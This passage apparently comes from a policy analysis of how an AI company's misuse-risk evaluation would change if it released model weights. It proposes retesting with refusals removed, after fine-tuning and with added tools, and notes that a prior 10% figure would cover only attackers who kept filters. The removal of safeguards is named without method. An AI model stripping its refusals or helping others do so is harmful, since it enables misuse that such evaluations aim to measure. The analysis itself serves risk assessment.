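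| Deployment | Anyone can run the model on their own hardware. The company takes no credit for filters, account checks or monitoring. |
| Users | Anyone, including larger firms and people working in other languages. |
| Threshold | Repeat test A with refusals removed, after fine-tuning and with added tools. Compare the results with those of the best models that people can already download, and add a margin for later improvements. |
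| Exclusions | Skilled groups and other languages no longer qualify. Repeat the biology test after fine-tuning. |
| Permitted conclusion | Specify the altered versions, the models used for comparison and the test date. Limit any claim about attackers to added risk on that date. |

The company would need outside help with the new tests, since it has said it can't recruit testers who match skilled criminals. If it released the weights and kept the old statement, the 10% figure would apply only to attackers who chose the version with filters.
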